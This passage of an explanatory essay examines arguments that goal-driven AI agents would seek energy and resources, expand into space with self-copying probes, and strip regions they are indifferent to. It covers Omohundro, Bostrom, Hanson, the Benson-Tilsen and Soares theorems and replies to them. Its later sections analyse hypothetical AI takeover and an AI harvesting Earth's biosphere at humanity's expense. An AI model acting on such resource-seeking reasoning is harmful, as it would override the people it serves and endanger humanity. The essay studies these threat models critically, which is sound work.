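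Saving energy this way takes more time. The computer needs extra steps to run backwards, and Hanson noted that the energy lost to friction in each operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. A reversible computer that takes ten times as long over an operation loses about a tenth as much energy. An agent with a deadline may therefore choose to run faster and lose more energy.

Hanson also argued that an intelligent agent could not make everything it does reversible, however good its hardware. A computer answering a fixed question can return to its starting state, but an agent wants to leave the world in a different state. If its goal is to have a bridge, and the finished bridge is more orderly than the materials, the agent has to use free energy to create that extra order. It could recover that energy only by taking the bridge apart, whereas it can take down the scaffolding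 without undoing its goal.

Observing the world causes another loss. Hanson imagined a robot searching a maze for food, which was blank tape where it could dump unwanted bits. If the walls never move, the robot can retrace its steps after eating and undo every measurement it made on the way. It will know that it has eaten but not where. If the walls move unpredictably, a wall the robot measured may be gone when it returns. It can't undo that measurement, so it has to either keep the record, which takes up memory, or erase it, which uses free energy.

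The robot can reduce this loss by summarising quickly. When it reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and keep only a record that the path leads nowhere. It could also think faster, to finish before the walls move, but then it would lose more to friction. Agents can exchange messages with little loss, because a sender that still remembers its message can help the receiver undo it.

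Hanson called his analysis preliminary and his model crude, but he thought that measuring a changing world might be the largest of these losses. Even an agent with perfect hardware would therefore need to keep acquiring free energy. Fifteen years before Omohundro's papers, Hanson wrote that regularly obtaining some kind of "entropic food" must be a common subgoal for such agents.

### Building with single atoms, or not building at all

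Omohundro thought that the principle behind reversible computing might also apply to building physical objects. When two atoms form a bond, they release energy, normally as heat. A machine with exact data on every atom's position could bring the atoms together slowly and store that energy, much as regenerative braking stores energy when a car slows down. He concluded that, given an exact enough model of the objects, there is in principle no minimum amount of heat that building them or taking them apart must produce.

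He illustrated such atomically precise construction with designs by the engineer Eric Drexler. One was a factory weighing one kilogram that would use 1.3 kilowatts to make about a kilogram of products an hour from acetone and air. Another was a mechanical computer in a cube about 400 nanometres wide that would use 60 nanowatts to do a billion calculations a second.

Drexler was in the audience and objected that Omohundro was "crediting the device with too much ability". He said the factory could make only a limited, though still broad, class of things, and certainly couldn't make them reversibly. The argument about heat therefore concerns what physics might permit, not a machine anyone had designed. When Omohundro asked how long such manufacturing would take to develop, Drexler estimated a few decades. Nearly two decades later, nobody has built either machine.

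An agent may save even more by replacing a physical thing with a simulation. Omohundro expected strong economic pressure in this direction, although he said he did not welcome the trend. Chess programs, for example, don't need wooden pieces, and two of them can finish a game in less time than a robot arm takes to pick up a piece. How far an agent will go depends on its utility function. An agent that values only wins can do without the board, but a simulation is no substitute if the agent values games between people at real tables.

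### What engineers have achieved

Hanson cited a tenfold fall every five years in the energy lost per logic operation, and expected the loss to drop below one bit's worth by 2015. Present chips are still far from that. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) described a superconducting memory bit that can flip using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. It is claimed to be a million times more efficient than today's chips, but it works at −269°C, and the energy used for cooling cancels much of that advantage.

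Conventional chips are still improving. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that a new IBM chip technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than its predecessor and could reach the market in about five years. But researchers at a United States national laboratory argued that such gains will soon slow as the easy ones run out (*Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, Sandia News). They are investigating reversible computing as a way past the limit.

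Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Vaire's co-founder told eeNews Europe that the company had limited the logic on its first chip to simple circuits, namely adders and shift registers, which move bits along a row. A saving on such circuits may not carry over to a full processor. Outside engineers consulted by Science News considered the chip a real advance but said the method is slow. Packing the chips closely together could make up for this, at a higher cost. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) also described Vaire's component as promising but in need of further demonstrations.

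Live Science's *MIT's chip stacking breakthrough could cut energy use in power-hungry AI processes* reported that AI hardware uses most of its energy to move data between components rather than to calculate. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are therefore stacking memory on top of logic circuits to shorten the distance data travels. Omohundro had suggested a software remedy for another bottleneck, the limited bandwidth between a computer's main memory and its small, fast cache. A self-improving system could store its data compressed in main memory and expand it only in the cache.

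AI systems have begun to do some of this design work. In *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Downing (2026) reported a startup's claim that its AI agents had designed a processor with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83. Both results come from tests done before the chip was manufactured. They are evidence that AI can help make computing more efficient, but not that the agents had any drive to do so, since the startup had given them the task.

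### Does efficiency reduce the appetite for resources?

An agent that gets more out of each unit might be expected to want fewer units. Whether it does depends on how scarce the resource was to begin with. Take the chess robot with 1,000 games to play, which expects to win 1000R/(1+R) of them with R units of computing power. If a better program makes each unit do the work of *e* old ones, it expects to win 1000eR/(1+eR). Setting the marginal utility of another unit equal to its cost, *c* wins, gives:

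1000e/(1+eR)² = c, so R = (√(1000e/c) − 1)/e

If this comes out below zero, the robot wants no units at all. Doubling efficiency means changing *e* from 1 to 2.

| Wins given up per unit | Units wanted before | Units wanted after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 343 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.08 |

When the robot must give up 5 wins for each unit of computing power, it already has enough to win more than 900 games. Doubling its efficiency leaves little more to gain, so it acquires fewer units. At 500 wins per unit, the robot has been using very little computing power, and the better program makes each unit much more valuable, so it acquires more than before. At 1,500 wins per unit, it acquired none before the improvement because a unit was not worth that many wins, but now it acquires some.

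The computing power does more useful work in every row. At a cost of 5 wins, the work rises from the equivalent of 13.1 old units to 19, an increase of 45 per cent. At a cost of 500, it more than doubles, from 0.41 to 1. Each new unit does the work of two old ones, so the robot wants more units only if the amount of useful work it wants more than doubles.

When an efficiency gain leads to more use, which offsets some of the savings, economists call this a rebound effect. When the increase in use is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865, he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places.

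Where electricity is scarce, more efficient computing can lead to a complete rebound, in which no energy is saved. The chip company Velaura AI (2026) claims its technology can save up to 500 watts on a typical 1,000-watt AI chip, and advertises this partly as a way to install more chips where power is limited. With the full saving, a data centre with 10 megawatts for its chips could run 20,000 of them instead of 10,000. If its owner installs all 20,000, it will use as much electricity as before.

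Live Science cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise by about 130 per cent, to around 945 terawatt-hours, by 2030. That increase alone doesn't establish a Jevons paradox, because demand for AI might be growing for reasons other than efficiency, and data centres might have used even more electricity with less efficient chips.

The resource balance principle gives another reason why an agent with several uses for a resource may not hold less of it after becoming more efficient. If the agent's chess program suddenly needs half as much memory, the agent can move the surplus to whichever part now has the highest marginal utility for memory. It will give up the surplus only if it would get more value in exchange than the extra memory would have in any of its parts. An agent that loses nothing by acquiring more of a resource will keep acquiring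 it, however efficient the agent becomes.

Efficiency can also make resources easier to acquire. A robot with a better program may spend less time arranging purchases, and a better engineer can build cheaper power stations. When acquiring each unit of computing power meant giving up 5 wins, doubling the robot's efficiency cut the amount worth acquiring from 13.1 units to 9.5. If the same improvement also halves the wins given up per unit to 2.5, the amount worth acquiring is 13.6 units, slightly more than before the improvement.

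## How far and how fast would such a system expand?

A chess robot that keeps finding cheaper ways to get computing power will eventually use up the supply it can easily reach. Omohundro expected such a system to search for more, and called this tendency an exploration drive. The system would also hurry, so that it could use the computing power for longer and keep rivals from getting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot finds a site for a power station that would add 10 wins a year, and that it has 50 years left to play. Building at once takes effort worth 100 wins and adds 500, a net gain of 400. If the robot waits five years, a better design will cut the effort to 20 wins and the station will still add 450, a net gain of 430. A robot with no rivals should wait. But if there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody else will take the site, the chance that the site will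 still be free after five years is only 77 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 333 wins, so the robot should build now.

Economists call the benefit of getting somewhere before anyone else a first-mover advantage. It can make an agent expand sooner than it would alone, even if the agent only thinks that a rival might appear.

In Omohundro's account, the search for energy leads to solar and fusion power, and then to space. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent confined to Earth can't reach most of the energy in its own solar system.

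This reasoning is the basis for the "rapid physical expansion and imperialism" in Omohundro's 2007 abstract. The expansion is rapid because an agent loses by waiting, and physical because the agent has to travel to matter and free energy, which are scattered through space. It becomes imperialism when others already hold these resources and the agent's utility function gives those others no weight.

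### A modest goal and a cheap probe

Bostrom argued that a machine should not be expected to stop at a modest level of resources, even if it lacks the desire for status that often leads people to gather wealth. His reason was that with mature technology an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything that serves its goal, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of resources.

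He expects expansion into space mainly because it could come to require very few resources. A von Neumann probe is an automatic spaceship that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. The agent has to develop and launch only one successful probe, and its copies carry out the rest of the expansion. If every probe made two more, 38 rounds of copying would produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars.

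Bostrom argued that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could use distant resources to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to keep strengthening the defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but he expected acquiring more to keep getting easier too, so the process "might well continue indefinitely".

Whether such a system expands without limit depends on how quickly the cost of resources declines. When the chess robot has R units of computing power, the next unit adds 1000/(1+R)² wins. At a constant cost of 5 wins per unit, it stopped at 13 units. If the cost instead declines as 5/R, the robot stops at about 198 units. If the cost declines as 5/R², the robot never stops, because the gain from another unit always exceeds the cost. Falling costs therefore always favour more expansion, but they make it unlimited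 only if they fall at least about as fast as the marginal utility of resources.

Bostrom described the likely result as a sphere of infrastructure centred on the home planet, with a radius growing at some fraction of the speed of light. The probes can copy themselves exponentially at first, but the speed of light then limits growth. In a region where matter is evenly spread, the sphere gains resources at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time since launch. Real growth would come in bursts as the probes reached new planets, stars and galaxies. It would end when the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of reach.

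This picture rests on four assumptions: the agent cares about the distant future, its probes can copy themselves using few resources, the copies keep serving its goal, and no rival is strong enough to stop them. Bostrom acknowledged that expansion may not be worth the resources for agents without efficient space technology, and that a late starter may find every accessible region taken. A goal with an early deadline also gives little reason to expand, since a probe that succeeds after the deadline can't help.

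### Would an impatient agent stop?

Omohundro's chess robot values a win in a million years as much as a win today. Many economic models instead use exponential discounting, in which a benefit loses a fixed percentage of its value for each year of delay. The sphere grows only as a fixed power of time, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces any such growth. One might therefore expect an agent that discounts this way to stop expanding at some point.

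Bostrom argued that discounting the future would not stop an agent from expanding. The present value of resources approaches zero the later the agent obtains them, but so does the present cost of obtaining them. For a probe launched 100 million years from now, discounting reduces the value and the cost by the same factor.

The algebra supports him on this point. Suppose a launch in year *t* costs *c*, and *d* years later it brings in resources worth V at that time. With a discount rate of *r*, the launch has a present value of:

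e^(−rt) × (V e^(−rd) − c)

The factor e^(−rt) shrinks as *t* increases but never becomes negative, so if a launch is worthwhile today, the same launch is worthwhile in 100 million years.

The delay between spending resources and gaining new ones, *d*, makes a large difference, however. In Bostrom's argument, its effect is a constant factor, which is reasonable when probes make short trips from one star to the next. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 8.4 years to reach it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the resources there need to be worth only about 1.5 times those spent on the launch, ignoring the time it takes to build anything on arrival.

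The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 5 million years to reach it. A launch is worthwhile only if the travel time *d* is less than ln(V/c)/r, where V is the value of the destination on arrival, c is the cost of the launch and r is the agent's annual discount rate. Even if Andromeda were worth 10³⁰ times the cost of the launch, the discount rate would have to be below about 0.0014 per cent a year. An agent that discounts at 5 per cent might therefore spread from star to star through the whole Milky Way without ever leaving it.

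Discounting matters even more when the agent has to pay for something before the expansion can begin. Suppose that developing the first probe costs F, and that the expansion then brings in a net gain of *kt*² in year *t*, following Bostrom's rate for a sphere. All the future gains together have a present value of:

∫ kt² e^(−rt) dt = 2k/r³

With *k* = 1, this is 2,000,000 at a discount rate of 1 per cent and 250,000 at 2 per cent. If F is 500,000, only the agent with the lower rate ever develops the probe. Bostrom noted that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing a technology. His argument shows that discounting need not stop an expansion already under way, but it can prevent one from starting or confine it to short hops.

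Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, gave several reasons to expect low discount rates in advanced civilisations. One reason for discounting is the risk of not surviving to enjoy a benefit, and a civilisation that has removed most threats to itself faces less of that risk. A selection effect may also operate, because only civilisations with low discount rates would undertake projects as long as interstellar travel. These reasons apply less clearly to an AI whose designers have given it a fixed discount rate.

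### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens when they could have come from so many places. They considered machines that nobody has built but known physics allows, and assumed that people could eventually copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

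Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines, which turn the planet's material into more solar collectors and launch them into orbit round the Sun. These collectors send power back to Mercury, so the mining speeds up. They assumed that each batch takes five years to process and put in place, that half of the planet's material is suitable, and that a third of the collected energy gets back to the miners. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart completely in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

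The collectors then power fixed launchers that accelerate the probes. Each probe carries a self-copying machine, which they assumed would weigh 30 grams, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. They compared this machine to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit for the machine's weight was 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying probe.

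| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as share of light speed | Launch mass with 30-gram machine | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect launch energy, 30-gram machine | Time to collect launch energy, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

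These times assume that the collectors surround the Sun and put all their power into the launches. The 500-tonne machine is about 17 million times heavier than the 30-gram one, but even in the slowest case the launches would take far less time than the journeys.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought the weakest parts of their design were its assumptions about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. To deliver 30 grams, a fission probe must weigh about 31 tonnes at launch if it slows down from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes if it slows down from 80 per cent of the speed of light.

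The number of probes needed for one to arrive also rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. They calculated that about 31 probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would be enough to reach each of the most distant galaxies, and used 40 to be safe. With ten times as much dust, reaching each of those galaxies would take hundreds of trillions of probes. They concluded that travel beyond the Milky Way's small group of galaxies would become problematic.

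The calculation supports Bostrom's assumption that expansion could require few resources, provided that somebody can build the self-copying machine. It doesn't show that an AI could build one, or how long the AI would take to learn how.

### Loyal copies and a race at the frontier

A probe in another galaxy would be millions of light years from its maker, so the maker could not correct it in time if its goal changed. Omohundro expected systems to copy themselves for protection. He also expected them to want to preserve the original, because a system can be more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

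Suppose a loyal copy adds 100 to the original agent's expected utility, and a disloyal one takes away 900 by seizing resources or attacking. Making the copy is worthwhile only if the chance of disloyalty is below 10 per cent. The risk grows when copies make copies. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of changing the goal, a line of copies has a 98 per cent chance of keeping it for two generations but only a 37 per cent chance for a hundred.

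Copies with different goals may then compete. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds" to settle "oases" around stars, where they grow and launch new seeds. Hanson argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Where nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled oases, he expected only colonists using the strategy with the highest sustainable average speed to stay near the leading edge, and those who stop to enjoy what they have found to fall behind.

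This argument for rapid expansion holds even if the colonists aren't rational agents of the kind Omohundro describes. Even if the first colonists had a wide range of goals and most preferred to settle down, the frontier would come to consist of those that kept moving. Enforcing a slower pace would be difficult. In an online discussion of his model, Hanson said that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

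Expanding at top speed can also leave many resources unused. According to *Burning Cosmic Commons*, an online post about the model, colonists use up the resources that help a seed quickly become a site for launching more seeds, and have no reason to wait and exploit the rest. The model therefore predicts what Hanson called "large quiet regions with vast unused resources". An agent following both of Omohundro's drives would prefer to use those resources, but might have to leave them if pausing to exploit them meant losing the race.

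Armstrong and Sandberg objected that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, which gives their goals many generations to change. If colonists instead launched directly at distant galaxies, they could reach almost every star in one or two steps. Selection would then have little opportunity to favour the fastest colonists, and the original agent's plan might survive. *Space races*, a follow-up to their work, examines whether even very aggressive colonists would leave significant resources behind.

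Armstrong and Sandberg also described how fear of rivals could lead a civilisation to expand even if it had no desire to use the galaxies it reached. Two civilisations may both be content to leave the universe empty, but neither can be sure that the other will. Since launching probes takes few resources, each reduces its risk by claiming the galaxies first, if only to station "police probes" in them. A civilisation that launches earlier can also reach more galaxies, because the universe's expansion keeps carrying some of them out of range.

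If this reasoning applies to aliens and their machines, the fact that we haven't seen any is evidence against some part of it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, but nobody has seen one. There may have been no civilisations to send them, or such probes may be impossible to build or hard to notice. The lack of sightings doesn't show which assumption is wrong, but it counts against the view that intelligent life is common and usually expands conspicuously.

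### Expand first, then wait

Sandberg and colleagues proposed an explanation in which the expansion does happen. Under their aestivation hypothesis, advanced civilisations quickly take control of large regions and then become dormant until the universe is colder. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer, as some animals do.

Waiting would help because Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature. Refrigeration can't exploit this, but the universe is cooling by itself. Its background radiation is now at about 3 K. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that in about 1.4 trillion years the surroundings will reach a final temperature of around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The same store of energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. Once the temperature stops falling, the civilisation would have no reason to keep saving its energy.

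The plan depends on an extremely long horizon. By the earlier formula, a gain of 10³⁰ justifies a delay of 1.4 trillion years only if the discount rate is below about five billionths of one per cent a year. Sandberg and colleagues replied that a civilisation able to pause itself could discount by the time it experiences instead of by the calendar, so the wait might seem to last only an instant. The civilisation would have to keep its members from using up the store early and protect its territory from rivals while paused.

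Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that physics gives no such reason to wait now. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and the hypothesis assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that is less disordered than it could be, and a civilisation can move the disorder there instead.

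An engine running on the heat that flows from a hot rock to a cold one can power the erasure of bits, with the disorder ending up in the cold rock, until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the rocks were at the start, and a colder universe doesn't increase that number. If the engine is perfectly reversible and no heat escapes into the background, a civilisation loses nothing by using it today rather than later.

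Bennett and colleagues found that a civilisation has a reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the differences within it. They cautioned that even this reason might disappear in a more realistic model of the universe, since they had left out complications such as the limits of insulation.

Their analysis gives a civilisation another reason to expand. After its rocks have reached the same temperature, it can build a large, insulated container and trap some of the colder background radiation inside. It then has a new temperature difference to exploit, and can repeat the process as long as it has matter for more containers. Even cold matter with no usable energy of its own would therefore be worth taking.

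## Can it be proved that an agent will strip regions it does not care about?

An agent that has a use even for cold rock would seem to have a use for an inhabited planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove something like this for agents that don't care what happens to the planet. They were partly answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

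Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work, which was to be presented as a poster at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. Benson-Tilsen and Soares credited the core idea of their model to a colleague, Benya Fallenstein.

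### A universe made of regions

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there.

The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it can assign some of them to each region, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has assigned. Each region then returns some resources, which may be fewer than the agent put in, or more:

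next pool = (present pool − resources assigned) ∪ (resources returned by each region)

The symbol ∪ means that the agent holds both collections. A resource can be energy, matter, or a machine or technique that makes further actions possible. For example, the agent might need a rocket to affect a distant region.

When time runs out, the agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the *n* regions:

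U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent's utility depends only on the final outcome. The agent compares every feasible strategy, meaning every sequence of actions that its resources allow, and carries out one with the highest utility. If several strategies tie, the model does not specify which one the agent picks.

### Logs, saws and cheap lunches

Suppose a chess robot's universe contains a tournament hall and a meadow, and the robot's utility is the number of trophies in the hall at the end. The robot gives the meadow the same value whatever state it is in, which is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares mean by an agent being indifferent to a region.

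A null action is one that yields no new resources. The robot performs a null action if it walks across the meadow, or if it uses up its own fuel mowing the grass. Picking up a log is a non-null action, because the robot gains a new resource.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent put in at every step, and yields something new at some step. Cutting wood is a cheap lunch if the robot still has its saw afterwards. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, such as picking up logs by hand. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources those plans leave idle. Cutting wood isn't compatible if the robot needs the saw in the hall at the same time.

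Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe "cheap lunches" as plans that recover the resources they use, and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later replace it. Their definition is stricter than their description. Building the panels uses energy before the panels produce any, so the plan meets the definition only if the panels are built and replace that energy within a single step. One could fix the definition by requiring only that the agent have no other use for the energy until the panels have replaced it.

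### From "some optimal strategy" to "every optimal strategy"

**Theorem 1.** If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then at least one of its optimal strategies includes a non-null action in that region.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy that takes only null actions in the region, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. It replaces those actions with the cheap lunch, which uses only idle resources and returns them at every step, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. The other regions end in the same states as before, and the agent doesn't care how this one ends. The new strategy therefore has the same utility as the old one, so it is optimal too.

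A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so where one exists, the result holds whatever the agent wants in other regions. But Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the agent will take anything. A robot with enough fuel to win every trophy does equally well whether or not it cuts wood.

**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility that an agent indifferent to a region can get from the other regions without taking anything from that region. If a compatible cheap lunch in that region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

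The proof compares a strategy that performs only null actions in the region with one that combines the cheap lunch with the better plan. The first gains no resources from the region, so it gets at most *u* elsewhere, while the second gets more than *u*. The region contributes the same utility in both cases because the agent is indifferent to it, so no strategy that takes nothing from it can be optimal. If the robot can win 100 trophies with its own fuel and 112 by burning wood as well, it will take something from the meadow.

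The step from "some" to "every" depends entirely on the resources making a better plan possible elsewhere. Omohundro's informal argument relied on the same premise, which Theorem 2 assumes instead of proving.

"Something" could also be very little, since a single log would satisfy the theorem. In discussing their results, Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that an indifferent agent will "strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". That is stronger than Theorem 2, which guarantees only one action that yields resources, and only if the agent has a use for them.

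### How much caring is enough?

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Let D be how much more the agent values the region's best possible state than its worst. If the cheap lunch allows a plan worth more than *u* + D elsewhere, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in the region.

The proof assumes the worst about taking and the best about leaving. Write V for what the better plan is worth elsewhere, and *m* and M for the region's lowest and highest values, so that M = *m* + D. Then:

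utility of taking ≥ V + m > u + D + m = u + M ≥ utility of leaving

Suppose the chess robot values an untouched meadow at 10 trophies and a bare one at nothing, so D is 10. With wood it can win 112 trophies, which is better than 100 trophies and an untouched meadow, together worth 110. It will therefore take something from the meadow even if that leaves the meadow bare.

If wood would raise the total only to 108 trophies, Theorem 3 no longer applies. If getting the wood would mean leaving the ground bare, the robot will spare the meadow, since 108 is less than the 110 it gets by sparing it. But if cutting the wood lowers the meadow's value only from 10 to 7, the robot gets 115 and cuts it. An agent spares a region it cares about only when it values what it would lose there more than what it would gain elsewhere.

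### Three bits in a village

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the theorems with a toy world they called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X represents disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, each multiplied by its region's weight.

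A small example has two regions, a workshop and a village, with three bits each. The workshop starts as 000, and each 1 there is worth 1 point. The village starts as 111, and each 1 there is worth *w* points. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent burns no village bits, it has to burn one workshop bit to set another to 1, and the workshop ends with a single 1. Burning one village bit lets it set one workshop bit to 1, and it can then burn a second workshop bit to set the third, so the workshop ends with two 1s. If it burns two village bits, the workshop still ends with two 1s. Burning all three lets it set the whole workshop to 111.

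| Value of each village 1 (*w*) | Burn none | Burn one | Burn two | Burn three | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Burn three |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | Burn three |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Burn one |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Burn one |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | Burn none |

An indifferent agent, with *w* at zero, burns the whole village. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved more generally that an agent indifferent to a region burns all of the region's bits, or all but one, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits. Suppose the agent left two of the region's bits unburned. If any bit elsewhere were still 0, the agent could burn one of the two to set it to 1. If no bit elsewhere were 0, the agent must have burned some bit elsewhere for energy, and it would have done better to burn the two spare bits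 and keep that bit as a 1.

Caring slightly about the village does not change what the agent does. When each 1 in the village is worth 0.3 points, the agent still burns all three bits. At 0.6 points it burns only one, and it leaves the village alone only when *w* is above 1.

Theorem 3 guarantees some burning only when 3 > 1 + 3*w*, which means *w* must be below two thirds. The agent still burns a little when *w* is 0.8, where the theorem does not apply. When *w* is 0.6, the theorem guarantees some burning, but two thirds of the village survives.

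At 1.2 the village is safe partly because it started out exactly as the agent wants it. If it had started as 110, the agent would have burned a workshop bit to turn the last village bit into a 1, and any villagers who preferred 110 would have lost it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected this to usually happen to a region with people in it, since human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them.

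Thorstad (2024) replied in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers would presumably choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it. In the example, though, a large weight protects the number of 1s in the village, which helps the villagers only if they want 1s, so the designers would also have to make the agent value the right things.

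Thorstad also found Theorem 3 unsurprising, because most decision-makers sometimes move resources around, and often should. A trade would be alarming if it took enough from humanity to disempower it permanently, but he found no argument in the paper that such trades are likely. The row for 0.6 supports his view, since an agent can satisfy the theorem while taking only part of what a region has.

He suggested several ways to prevent the worst trades. For example, the agent could multiply the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had themselves accepted that people could avoid the problem by not building maximisers, or by giving maximisers goals that include the right concern for human regions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to specify such a goal, which the theorems don't settle.

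### The energy in a square metre of land

Applying Theorem 2 to Earth requires evidence that Earth offers something like a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cited estimates by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds 10⁸ joules on average. Burning all of that living matter would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. They didn't estimate the resources a machine would use to collect this energy, but they thought it implausible that it would use more than it gained, given how readily humans have made a surplus from the same land.

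There is far more energy outside the biosphere than in it. In less than a thousandth of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as all the living matter on land contains. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that this wouldn't protect an indifferent agent's neighbours, because the agent can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. All that matters is whether the biosphere holds more energy than the agent would use to harvest it.

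In the 2016 model, it follows directly that the agent will strip regions it does not care about, because it can act in every region at once. A real agent with a limited number of machines would send them first to where they would gain the most. It might therefore reach Earth later, but the delay alone would not prevent it from stripping Earth.

The abundance of resources elsewhere matters much more for an agent that is not quite indifferent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. If so, the agent has reason to spare them even when D in Theorem 3 is only slightly above zero. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also estimates a small effect: keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a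 month and reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepts that an AI that wanted to preserve humans could do so with a negligible share of its resources. But it argues that the AI would do so only if it preferred that to everything else it could achieve with 800 gigawatts, about 100 watts for each of eight billion people. It points out that most humans don't spare the sugar that would keep the nearest anthill well fed.

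The main question is therefore whether an AI would care about people at all. Christiano thought that preferences form messily and that few minds would reliably have no concern at all for the civilisation that made them. Soares thought that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it entirely the right goals. He also expected that an AI which cared about something like humans might remake them to suit itself, much as the Bit Universe agent rewrites 110 as 111.

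### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their proofs aren't difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. Much of the result is built into the definitions. A "cheap lunch" never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it had, and the resources a region returns depend only on what happens in that region, so the villagers in the Bit Universe can't go to the workshop and destroy it.

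*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that acquiring resources in the real world takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. The 2016 model leaves out most of these effects. Its agent can cut wood without taking any attention away from the hall, and every action has a guaranteed result.

The boundaries between regions are also artificial, as the two authors conceded. Smoke from a burning meadow, for example, can drift into a tournament hall. Valuing each region separately and adding up the results rules out goals that depend on how regions compare, such as wanting two gardens to match.

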